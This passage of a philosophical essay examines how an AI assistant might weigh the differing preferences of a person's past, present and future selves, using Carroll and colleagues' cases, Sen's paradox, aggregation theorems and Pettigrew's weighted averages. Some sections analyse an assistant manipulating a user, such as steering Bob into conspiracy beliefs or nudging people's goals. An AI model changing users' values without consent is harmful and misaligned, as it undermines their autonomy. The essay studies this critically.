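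It is less clear whether Pettigrew's test does better on the happy parent. The case first appeared as an objection to Thaler and Sunstein, because it seemed wrong for a government to nudge a man away from the childless life he wanted. With these numbers, Pettigrew's own test allows the nudge, because the man would favour adopting once he took his later self into account. Adopting may be what he should choose, but many people would still want him to work that out himself.

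The test also requires the weights, which are hard to discover. Pettigrew thinks people have some obligation to give weight to all their selves, with more weight for a self that has made sacrifices or will bear most of the consequences, and possibly none for one whose values are morally abhorrent. Beyond that, they are free to favour selves they identify with. A government could look for evidence of the weights in what people say about their future selves and in their past choices.

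Often people haven't set any weights. Pettigrew would then permit a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would set them to favour it, both before and after being nudged. Without this limit, the government would be choosing people's goals for them. The man who ends up a happy parent might endorse his new goals on reflection, which on some accounts is all that autonomy requires, but Pettigrew objects to the power involved. Choosing the man's goals for him would be wrong for the same reason as compulsory party propaganda in schools. The objection applies to any actor with great power over someone's life, which could well include an assistant that someone consults about everything.

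### The same scores and opposite verdicts

All these tests use only what the selves value. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Diana's scores match Bob's exactly, and the actions change her state of mind in the same way as his. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want anyone to show Bob conspiracy theories.

Any formula that uses only the scores, the actions and the way selves change gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer, whether it adds the scores, weights them or looks for agreement. If the right answers differ, the formula is wrong about either Bob or Diana.

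Carroll and colleagues describe a single problem that begins at random as either Bob's case or Diana's, and hold that any objective will go wrong in one of the two. Taken literally, this is too strong, because their objectives can depend on everything that happens, including which situation the person is in. A designer could therefore write one that follows natural Bob in his case and energised Diana in hers. They accept that this is easy for simple examples, but it works only because the designer has already judged both cases and written those judgements into the objective. Nobody could do this for a social media feed, which may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics in thousands of ways.

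A natural objection is that the description leaves too much out, because any important difference between Bob and Diana should appear in their scores or in how their situations are described. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything that matters as numbers. They add that if points mean different things to different people, Bob's and Diana's scores could be perfectly accurate and still match.

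The unanimity rule can treat Diana and Bob the same even if their numbers differ. With only two actions to choose from, as here, any disagreement between selves leads to inaction, so measuring Diana's preferences more precisely would not distinguish her from Bob.

Other information might, such as whether Bob misread the evidence. Diana presumably got a personal trainer to be pushed, while Bob may never have asked for conspiracy theories. These facts concern consent and how each person came to hold a view. A designer could include them but would have to decide how much each one counts, which is the judgement the formula was supposed to supply.

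The argument also depends on the claim that the assistant ought to nudge Diana, which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. They themselves mark inaction as roughly acceptable for her. If it is acceptable, the unanimity rule gets both cases right by doing nothing in each. So the conclusion that no formula can get both right holds only if leaving Diana on the couch is a mistake. That hardly seems a mistake for one evening, though it might be one after a year.

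### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either a prude reads it, a man with fewer scruples reads it, or nobody does.

| Reader | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
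|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | first | second | third |
| The other man | third | first | second |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but he would like even more for the prude to be made to read it.

Suppose each man may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude prefers that nobody read it, so nobody reading it should rank above the prude reading it. The other man prefers to read it, so his reading it should rank above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man, so by unanimity the prude reading it should rank above the other man reading it. Each of the three options then ranks below another, so none is acceptable.

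The paradox requires only the principle that an option everyone prefers is better, not a veto. It arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. Selves often have such preferences about each other.

Suppose Nora is serious on weekdays and relaxed at weekends, and her assistant could get her a trashy thriller. Weekday Nora would prefer that neither self read it, but if one must, she would rather skim it herself on a Tuesday than let her weekend self lose two days to it. Weekend Nora would enjoy reading it, but she would most like her weekday self to read it, because she thinks that self badly needs some fun. The two selves rank the options as the prude and the other man do.

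The baseline determines which kind of paternalism results. If the baseline is doing nothing, and that leaves the thriller unread, weekday Nora already has her first choice and vetoes everything else. The assistant then refuses to get weekend Nora a book for her own Saturday. If the baseline is what would happen if each self decided for its own days, weekend Nora reads the book. Both selves prefer a weekday reading to that, so the assistant gives weekday Nora the thriller on Tuesday, even though she would rather not read it at all.

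### Ignoring interference, or letting the present self decide

One way out is to ignore each self's preferences about how other selves spend their time. The assistant then considers only that weekday Nora doesn't want to read the thriller on weekdays and that weekend Nora wants to read it at weekends, so it gets her the book on Saturday.

This works for Nora because little is at stake, but in other cases it would discard preferences that matter a great deal. Natural Bob could still object to the first conspiracy theory, because he would see it before he changed, but not to anything the assistant showed him afterwards. The assistant would also ignore Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests.

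Letting each self score only his own days would also leave some selves unable to compare the plan with inaction. Anxious Charlie exists only if the assistant frightens Charlie, so he would have a score for the plan and none for inaction, and his preference between them would be undefined. To say that his −5 is worse than calm Charlie's −1, the designer must compare points between selves, and the unanimity rule was attractive because it avoided that.

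A narrower version would ignore only preferences about things that don't affect one's own life. The unhappy poet's complaint would still count, because he objects to the life he is living, but weekday Nora's would count only if the thriller kept her up until three on Monday morning. Most of what one self does affects the next, through money, memory or lack of sleep, so the designer would have to decide how large an effect must be to count.

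The other reply lets each self decide about its own moment. The assistant does what the person currently wants for the present and doesn't change her mind without her agreement. The table compares this with the unanimity rule, where the baseline is placing no order for Alice and leaving the book unread for Nora.

| Person | Unanimity rule | The present self decides |
|---|---|---|
| Derek | refuses to help | helps him start, and stops when he asks |
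| Charlie | frightens him | asks him first |
| Diana, tired | leaves her alone | leaves her alone |
| Bob, before any change | shows no conspiracy theories | shows no conspiracy theories |
| Alice, wanting fast food | refuses the order | places the order |
| Nora, at the weekend | refuses the thriller | gets the thriller |

This looks much less paternalistic. Derek gets his chance, and the unhappy poet can end it. The drawback appears in Nora's case, where both selves would have preferred her to read the book on a weekday. But giving her any control over her own Tuesdays means accepting an outcome that both selves rank below another.

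A more serious problem is that no self can protect itself against a later one. Alice gave her instruction because she knew she would be tempted, and now the assistant ignores it at the first temptation. The transplant patient described earlier can switch off his reminders in the one mood in which he resents them. Present authority is most attractive when a choice can be undone, as Derek's can if he can go back to his old job, and least attractive when a decision made in a few minutes lasts for decades.

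The condition about agreement is also essential. Without it, the assistant could turn Bob into a believer and then legitimately give him what he now asks for. Myopic reward lacks this condition, and it failed the clickbait case.

### When a parent may intervene

Every day, parents override their children's wishes for the children's own good, and few people object to all of it. Parents also shape what their children will later value. Pettigrew observes that nobody can be the only source of their own goals, because the first ones have to come from others, such as family, friends or the surrounding society. A parent therefore can't keep a child free of influence by doing nothing, since the child will pick up values from someone else.

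Suppose an eight-year-old girl hates practising the violin. As an adult, she would be glad if her parents had made her continue, and sorry if they had let her stop. Under the unanimity rule, her eight-year-old self can end the lessons by vetoing them, and she could veto vaccinations and bedtime too.

Requiring only later approval would allow the lessons, but it would also allow indoctrination. A daughter whose parents raise her in a closed sect may grow up sincerely grateful for it. This is the happy parent's problem again, except that the daughter had hardly any settled values to begin with.

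A test between these two would set the child's veto aside and require the approval of every adult she might become, including those she would become if her parents held back. Approval from an adult who owes her opinions to the intervention would not be enough. The violin lessons pass because the woman who had stopped would also have wanted them, but the sect fails because the woman who grew up outside it would be appalled to have been raised in it.

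This test can still be too strict. If just one of the adults a child might become hated music, her veto would end the lessons, just as the unhappy poet's veto ended Derek's hopes. Parents would probably ask how likely the child was to become that adult and how much she would mind the lessons, which means comparing her loss with the other possible adults' gains.

It also requires a reason to disregard the child. The usual reason is that she can't yet understand what she would be giving up, which stops applying as she grows up. Her refusal to practise deserves much more respect at sixteen than it did at eight. Tired Diana and energised Diana are the same age and know the same things, so there is no similar reason to disregard the tired one. A trainer that overruled her as a parent would be treating an adult as a child because she was tired.

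## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

So far, the selves have disagreed only about what would be good. Carroll and colleagues' model uses the same probabilities for what will happen for every self. But moods alter people's forecasts as well as their wishes, so the selves may all favour an action for contradictory reasons.

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a cottage in a village that may get a railway station. Call the outcome W if the station comes and L if it doesn't. Her sociable self would like a station and expects one. Her solitary self would hate a station and is confident that none will come. Not buying is worth 0 to both.

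| | Chance of W | Value of W | Value of L | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 (sociable) | 0.9 | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Self 2 (solitary) | 0.1 | −8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Self 1 expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 from buying. Self 2 also expects 0.1, because it swaps self 1's probabilities and values between the two outcomes. A designer who averages their probabilities and, separately, their values expects −3.5 and refuses a purchase that both selves want.

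Refusing seems better than buying. If the true chance of a station is $p$, buying is worth $9p-8$ to self 1 and $1-9p$ to self 2. Self 1 gains only if the chance is above 8/9, and self 2 only if it is below 1/9, so they can't both gain. If the chance is between those two figures, each self loses by its own values. This argument doesn't compare one self's points with the other's. Also, whatever happens, one self will lose 8 and the other will gain 1. The argument for buying is that both selves want to, which is normally all the unanimity rule requires.

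An assistant that applied the rule with one shared set of probabilities would never buy the cottage. The problem arises when the assistant uses each self's own forecasts, which may happen without the designer intending it. For example, if the assistant asks the woman in each mood whether she approves of the purchase, her answers combine what she wants with what she expects.

### Spurious unanimity

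In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour, which the country would get at no cost. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many people and goods that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects only a little extra traffic and convenience.

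Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. A preference alone isn't a reason, so the outsider has to look at why people hold it, and their reasons conflict. Choosing between those reasons requires a principle that unanimity doesn't supply. He doesn't conclude that the outsider should oppose the bridge. The case against the cottage goes further because, with the numbers in that example, no shared forecast has both selves gaining.

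Small differences of opinion are enough to produce such cases. Suppose one self puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and a spinner stops on red one time in three. The first self then gives a 53 per cent chance that it either rains or stays dry with the spinner on red, and the second gives 47 per cent. If the first prefers tea to coffee and the second prefers coffee to tea, both will choose a bet that gives tea if this event happens and coffee if it doesn't over a fair coin toss between the two drinks.

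Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists feel the reverse, and each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. Mongin would give this agreement no weight either. This seems too strict, because nobody has made a mistake and both groups will still be glad of the bridge once it is built. Mongin's reasoning would also require an assistant to ignore the bargain over Diana's workouts, since tired Diana accepts a workout only for the chore that comes with it, while energised Diana wants the workout itself.

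### Why compromise fails when beliefs differ

When selves share their beliefs, unanimity fits well with adding up their values. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered individuals who all use the same probabilities and rank options by expected value. He proved that if the overall ranking is also based on expected value with those probabilities, and respects unanimity, the overall value of each option must be a weighted sum of its values to the individuals.

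The proof has two steps. If two plans give every self the same expected total, unanimity requires the overall ranking to treat them as equal, so overall value can depend only on the selves' totals. Now toss a coin between two plans. Each self's expected total lies halfway between its totals for the two plans, and the overall value must lie halfway too. Only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, behaves this way for every such lottery. As Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, explains, researchers have since proved versions of the theorem in several more general settings. (The sum that chose an action every self opposed, in an earlier example, was of a different kind, because the action changed which self did the scoring.)

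Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that when selves have different beliefs, combining their probabilities into one set and their values into another can't work. They assume that the combined belief depends only on the selves' beliefs, and the combined values only on their values. They also assume that the method adopts any belief every self holds, and never picks an option when every self prefers the same alternative. The only methods that meet all these conditions take the combined belief from a single self.

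The cottage example shows why. Suppose the method combines the first pair's beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1, into 0.5. A second pair of selves has the same values, but both put the chance of a station at 0.5. Both would refuse to buy, so the method must reject the purchase for them. Since the combined belief and the combined values are the same for both pairs, the method must also reject the purchase for the first pair, who both want to buy.

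Choosing another number between 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't help, because we can change the stakes. If the possible loss is 8.9 instead of 8, both selves still want to buy, but both would refuse if they shared any estimate of the chance between about 0.101 and 0.899. As the loss approaches 9, this range expands to cover every number between 0.1 and 0.9, so the combined belief has to be one self's own. Under the full theorem, it must be the same self's belief on every question.

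Mongin proved a related result in 1995 without assuming that beliefs and values combine separately. He required only that the overall ranking maximise expected value, as the individuals' rankings do. If it must follow every strict preference that all of them share, one individual dictates either the beliefs or the values. If it must also be indifferent whenever they all are, and prefer an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody ranks it lower, then in general no such ranking exists. The proof first applies unanimity to an agreement with shared reasons, which ties the overall beliefs and values to the individuals'. It then applies unanimity to a spurious agreement, which contradicts those ties.

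Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that if two expected-value maximisers differ in both beliefs and values, the only expected-value maximisers who respect every strict preference the two share are those two themselves. A compromise that adopts self 1's beliefs but gives some weight to self 2's values will therefore violate some shared preference. At a 0.9 chance of a station, the cottage is worth 0.1 by self 1's values and −7.1 by self 2's, so the compromise refuses to buy if self 2's values get more than about 1.4 per cent of the weight. If the weight is smaller, a gamble with higher stakes for self 2 leads to the same refusal.

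That result assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* lets the prize's value depend on circumstances, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather. Compromise then becomes possible, but only under very restrictive conditions.

These theorems don't apply to the unanimity rule, because it picks a plan without ranking all the others. The rule can therefore select the plan to buy the cottage without contradiction, but buying it may still be a mistake.

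### Counting agreement only where beliefs match

One repair is to let unanimity count only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved in 2004 that this makes compromise possible again, with the overall values a weighted sum of the individuals' values and the overall belief a weighted average of their beliefs. Everyone agrees on the chances of a coin toss, so Harsanyi's argument still determines the overall values when prizes depend on one. Agreement about other events determines the overall belief in a similar way. The two selves disagree about the station, so the combined choice no longer has to follow their shared wish to buy, and −3.5 becomes an acceptable answer.

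When new evidence arrives, averaging the selves' beliefs before updating them can give a different result from averaging them afterwards. Suppose the woman sees surveyors in the village, which is three times as likely if a station is coming as if it isn't. Self 1's probability of a station rises from 90 to 96 per cent and self 2's from 10 to 25 per cent, for an average of 61 per cent. If we average first, the combined probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) avoids this discrepancy by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically, which here means multiplying the two selves' odds and taking the square root. The odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to even odds before the evidence and 3 to 1 after it. Updating the even odds also gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, so the order doesn't matter.

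Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and very few white ones, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both answer that it is very unlikely. Anyone who drew black would have said it was very likely, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even. If the two had told each other what they drew, they would have agreed with the observer.

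*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this to object to the 2004 repair. The restricted condition may require a planner to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop if they pooled what they know, yet a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could do that pooling. A person's selves share more information than strangers do, but a mood can make some memories easier to recall and others harder.

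Recent work extends averaging to people who hold a range of probabilities. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if unanimity counts only where tastes are the same, every probability in the group's range must be a weighted average of probabilities from the individuals' ranges. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a companion condition whose complementary implication starts from each combination of the individuals' probabilities. These extensions don't justify the agreement to buy the cottage. If the selves gave ranges of 70–90 and 10–30 per cent, the averaged value would still be −3.5 at every probability.

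### Ruling out bets

Requiring identical beliefs would also forbid some sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company that will earn 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial 1 million if it fails. Agnes puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30 per cent, but he will provide the million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million. Both would want the deal at any chance of success above one in six, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds.

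Ann thinks the chance of a high oil price is two in three, and Bill thinks it is one in three. If they bet a dollar each on the price, both expect to win, but no shared belief would make both of them want the bet. Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to ordinary dominance. Everyone affected by a change must still prefer it by their own beliefs, but there must also be at least one belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The case of Agnes and Barry meets this standard, while the oil bet and the cottage case do not.

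The second condition is equivalent to a test that uses only people's values. For every way of weighting the parties, some outcome must give a positive weighted sum of gains. With equal weights on the two selves, the sum for the cottage is −3.5 whether or not the station comes, so the purchase fails. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a belief and tries to make everyone gain, while the other picks weights and tries to make the weighted gain as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same whoever moves first. When the weights are known, the best belief is certainty in the outcome with the highest weighted gain.

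An assistant could run this test without knowing what any self believes, which is an advantage when some of the selves don't exist yet. But the result depends on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose we add a third outcome, that the village becomes a paradise, worth 100 to each self, although both consider it impossible. If both gave paradise a 4 per cent chance and split the rest equally between W and L, each would expect 0.64 from buying, so buying the cottage now passes the test. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this by considering only beliefs that lie between the ones people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so all of them may be wrong.

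Adding the no-betting condition to the unanimity rule would make inaction more common, since fewer plans could count as improvements on the baseline. The condition may also be too narrow for people without precise probabilities, as Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*.

### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

Anyone who keeps ordinary efficiency has to accept the bets. The computer scientist Andrew Critch worked out the consequences, first in an early version in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between a woman and a man. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. She is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and he is 90 per cent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split gives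 each of them 20. If the robot instead gives her the whole cake when it is red and him the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their satisfaction can do as well for both. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. Above two thirds it gives her everything and below one third it gives him everything, whatever the colour. (At exactly one third or two thirds it is indifferent between two options, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.) An efficient robot needs weights that change with what it observes. At each step it chooses the action $\alpha$ that maximises

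$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1(\alpha)+w_2\,P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2(\alpha)$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights, and $P_1(o\mid a)$ is the probability the first person assigned in advance to the observations $o$, given the robot's actions $a$. $E_1(\alpha)$ is the total she now expects if the robot takes action $\alpha$. The second person's terms work the same way. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives her nine times his weight, so she gets the whole cake.

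To prove this, Critch and Russell allow the robot to choose between policies at random. The pairs of expected totals it can offer then form a shape without dents, and every efficient policy lies on the edge, where it maximises some weighted sum of the two. The weights work exactly like the probabilities of two rival accounts of the world, so the robot should update them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If both people hold the same beliefs, the evidence never favours either of them, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum reappears as a special case.

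The shift can become drastic over time. If one self assigns a probability of 60 per cent to what actually happens each day and another assigns it 40 per cent, weights that start equal reach about 58 to 1 after ten days. A person's anxious self, who keeps predicting disasters that don't come, would soon have almost no say in how the assistant treats her, even in matters where her fears make no difference.

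The result looks even harsher in the cottage example. An efficient assistant with equal starting weights buys the cottage. If the station then comes, the solitary self must live beside a railway it hates, and its weight drops to a ninth of the other self's. When the woman later wonders whether to pay for soundproofing, the assistant gives little weight to the self that needs it. The theorem is correct about what efficiency requires when beliefs differ, but this requirement may be a reason to want less than full efficiency. The no-betting condition also rules out the cake policy, since she gains from it only if the chance of red is above two thirds and he gains only if it is below one third.

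### Whether refusing the bet is paternalistic

Refusing to buy the cottage overrules every self, which looks like plain paternalism. Gilboa and colleagues consider the objection that people should be as free to act on their beliefs as on their tastes, but they don't accept it, partly because we ask experts how likely something is but not what we should enjoy. They find the objection least convincing for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund that earned half the market return could hardly defend itself by saying that it had adopted an optimistic belief on its members' behalf.

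An assistant is in a similar position when it acts for selves who aren't present. Two neighbours who bet on a football match each risk their own money, but the woman's present self may buy the cottage and leave a later self to live in it for thirty years. The objection is stronger when the present self asks for the purchase and the assistant knows no more about railways than she does.

Often the assistant needn't overrule anyone. It could tell the woman that in another mood she puts the chance of a station at 10 per cent, and ask what she makes of that. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who began with the same probabilities can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Selves with nearly the same memories might move closer together, and if they settle on any shared figure, at least one of them will stop wanting the cottage. Critch and Russell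 assume that such discussion has already happened and failed. If it has, refusing is paternalistic, though perhaps justified when the loser would suffer for decades.

Refusing also requires the assistant to separate beliefs from values, which may not be possible from choices alone. Suppose self 1 actually puts the chance of a station at 0.5 and values W at 1.8 and L at −1.6. Each probability multiplied by its value is the same as before, so she makes the same choice about the cottage. Self 2 could likewise put the chance at 0.5 and have the reverse values. The two selves would then share a belief and both gain in expectation, so their agreement would not be spurious. An assistant that infers people's values from their choices would have to ask them separately for their forecasts, and trust the answers.

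### Different discount rates

Agreement can also depend on people weighing the future differently. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, imagine a couple deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the baby but worries about the adult it will become. Her partner finds babies dull and expensive but looks forward to a grown-up child. Ana gives the second period, when the child is grown, almost full weight, while he gives it very little. If the household counts both equally, the numbers are as follows, where having no child is worth 0.

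| | First period | Second period | Weight on second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Her partner | −1.9 | 18 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average values | 0.03 | 8 | any positive weight | above 0 |

Both would rather not have a child, but by the average of their values, having one is better at any discount rate. If they swapped discount rates, both would want the child, with totals of 1.76 for Ana and 15.92 for her partner. The weight on the second period plays the same role as probability in the cottage example, and it leads to a similar theorem. Suppose people discount the future differently and nobody's values within a period are a weighted combination of the others'. Billot and Qu prove that if the group also adds up weighted values over time, it can respect unanimity only by adopting one member's preferences entirely. Zuber, and Jackson and Yariv, had already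 found this for people with constant discount rates.

Billot and Qu propose to count an agreement only if it still holds under every reshuffling of discount rates among the members. The group can then average the discounting and the values separately. But averaging the discounting makes the group inconsistent over time. If one person multiplies value by 0.99 for each period of delay and another by 0.1, their average weights for the first three periods are 1, 0.545 and 0.495. The group discounts the second period heavily against the first but hardly discounts the third against the second, so it will keep planning to be patient later. To avoid this, Billot and Qu apply the condition only to plans that differ in the same two periods, and require that the group's preferences not change merely because time passes.

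The couple's agreement is harder to call spurious than the agreement on the cottage. In the cottage case, the station will either come or not, and one self will turn out to have been badly wrong. But nothing that happens will show that Ana or her partner discounted the future incorrectly, and taking an average is not enough to justify a rule that gives them a child neither of them wants. The same doubt applies when a young self and a middle-aged self both reject a pension plan, one because retirement is too far away to matter and the other because she dislikes the investments. Anyone who wants to disregard their agreement has to show that the young self's impatience is a mistake rather than a preference.

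## Rules that let some selves lose

An assistant that refuses to buy the cottage overrules selves that agree with each other. The main rivals to the unanimity rule overrule selves that disagree. They can carry out a plan that some self ranks below doing nothing, so a single veto doesn't stop them. Three such rules, and a bargaining rule that keeps the vetoes, work as follows:

- The sum picks the option with the highest total across all the selves.
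- Maximin picks the option under which the worst-off self does best.
- Minimax regret works out how far each self falls short of the most it could get from any option. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- The Nash bargaining product, described earlier as a way to choose among survivors, multiplies the selves' gains over the baseline. It considers only options that leave no self below the baseline.

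| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Sum | Smaller total | Larger regret | Product of gains over N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| A | 12 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 6 | excluded |
| B | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 | excluded |
| C | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The sum and minimax regret select A, although it leaves self 2 one point worse off than inaction would. The Nash product selects C. Maximin ties C with D because self 1 gets 5 from each, and the usual tie-break, which compares the next-worst-off self, selects C.

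### What each rule has to compare

Now suppose we double all of self 2's scores, which changes none of its preferences, even between lotteries.

| Rule | Choice | Probability of A with lotteries | Choice after doubling | Probability of A after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| Maximin | C | 0.40 | A | 0.71 |
| Minimax regret | A | 0.60 | C | 0.43 |
| Nash product | C | 0.47 | C | 0.47 |
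| Unanimity rule | C | 0.11 to 0.83 | C | 0.11 to 0.83 |

Doubling self 2's rewards helps it under the sum and minimax regret, because its losses now look larger. Under maximin, doubling hurts self 2, because it now looks well off and the rule picks A, the option self 2 would veto.

To apply the sum or minimax regret, we have to know how much a point for one self is worth in points for the other, but not which self is better off overall. Adding ten points to every score in self 2's column would therefore leave A as the choice under both rules. Maximin does require knowing which self is better off, and the extra ten points would change its choice from C to A.

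*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that people can easily manipulate the sum of utilities by rescaling the ones they declare. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the difference between the sum and the Nash product to two views of what utilities mean. Under the Nash product, utilities only record each party's choices between gambles, while under the sum they measure something real, such as willingness to pay.

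We could try to put the selves on a common scale by setting each self's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. A and B then tie in the running example, with a sum of 1 each. If we instead divide each self's scores by their standard deviation across the five options, B beats A by 5.31 to 5.22. A won comfortably with the original numbers, so the choice of scale decides the result.

The 0-to-1 scale also depends on options that nobody wants. Adding an option F, worth −6 to self 1 and 3 to self 2, would widen self 1's range from 9 points to 18. The difference between A and B would then count half as much for self 1, and B would have the highest sum. So a self that can imagine worse disasters would have less influence over ordinary choices.

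### Bob under the rival rules

The rival rules do badly in the case where inaction seemed most clearly right. If the assistant shows conspiracy theories at a fraction $q$ of the steps, natural Bob averages $10-110q$ points per step and believing Bob averages $-100+200q$.

| Rule | Share of steps with conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Sum | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 65% |
| Maximin | 35% |
| Nash product | 0% |
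| Unanimity rule | 0% |

Maximin and minimax regret look for a compromise between the two Bobs, even though one of them need never exist.

These results fit the doubts Carroll and colleagues had about such rules after preliminary work. They are more confident that minimax regret would have problems. Regan and Boutilier proposed it for an assistant that can't tell which of several reward functions is correct. But it requires comparing regret across reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues argue that someone could always set the comparison to favour manipulation. In Bob's case, multiplying believing Bob's scores by ten raises the share of conspiracy theories to 95 per cent and dividing them by ten lowers it to 15 per cent, but no positive multiplier lowers it to zero.

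### Pettigrew's weighted average

A person might reasonably care more about some of her selves than others. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) develops the weighted average he later used to judge nudges, and applies it to past, present and future selves.

One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She currently scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and score police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of $w$ and her future self a weight of $1-w$, police work is worth $3w+10(1-w)$ and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if $w$ is below 5/7.

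The unanimity rule would leave her in whichever job was the baseline, because her present self would veto a move into the police and her police self, which scores conservation at 1, would veto a move out.

Pettigrew averages values but not forecasts. The members of a group could complain if the person deciding for them used only her own values, but not if she used her own best estimate of the facts, because everyone wants that estimate to be accurate. The woman considering the cottage would therefore use her current forecast. With equal weights on her two selves' values, she would refuse to buy it in either mood.

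The weights are harder to justify. Pettigrew leaves people fairly free to set them, which suits someone making her own decision better than an assistant that has to guess them. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and scores can be separated. Natural Bob's score for a life as a contented conspiracy theorist may already reflect how much that later contentment matters to him. If so, a separate weight would count it twice.

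Their other objection is that reassessing the weights at every decision can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose that in January Aneri gives her present self 60 per cent of the weight. Police work scores 5.8, so she starts training. By June she feels the same about both jobs but gives her present self 80 per cent. Police work now scores 4.4, so she drops out, having wasted five months. An assistant could hold her to the January weights, but it would need a reason to trust her judgment in January over her judgment in June.

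The weighted average also needs a common scale. Pettigrew considers asking a person to imagine being each of her selves and to rank the results. This may work for a mood she was in this morning, but it's much less reliable for the parent she might become, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such empathy is impossible. Pettigrew rejects the usual ways of setting a scale, including the 0-to-1 method, though he thinks a related method can work.

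Even with a scale and weights, the answer can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose a man is considering adopting a girl, and his present self scores that life and a childless one at 7 each. A year after adopting her, he still wouldn't know whether she was an introvert or an extrovert, but he would have grown to love whichever she was. He would score having a daughter of that type at 10 and of the other type at 0. If the outcome is just "adopts", his later self scores it at 5, the average of equally likely scores of 10 and 0, and the weighted average across his selves favours staying childless. If the outcome includes the girl's temperament, his later self scores what actually happens at 10, and the weighted average favours adopting.

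(The 2018 draft has its own example of this problem, but its probabilities don't match the evidence it describes. With matching probabilities, both descriptions give the same answer.)

Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. In this case, that favours adopting. An assistant following his advice would have to know what matters to selves that don't exist yet.

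### Selves that discount differently

Fixed weights don't guarantee consistency either. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) study a group that shares one stream of consumption. They note that the group could be one person's competing motives. Each member multiplies a reward's value by a constant fraction for every period of delay, and no two members use the same fraction.

They require the group's ranking of plans to follow any strict preference that all members share, and to be time-consistent. Time consistency means that the order of two plans stays the same if both are given the same new first period, or if the periods in which they are identical are changed in the same way in both. They prove that a ranking that meets both conditions must be identical to one member's ranking.

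Suppose one self multiplies a reward by 0.5 for each day of delay, another multiplies it by 0.8, and the assistant averages their totals. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because the 15 is worth 9.75 on average. Offered 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, it prefers the 15, by 6.675 to 6.5. So it plans to wait for the 15, but when tomorrow comes it takes the 10.

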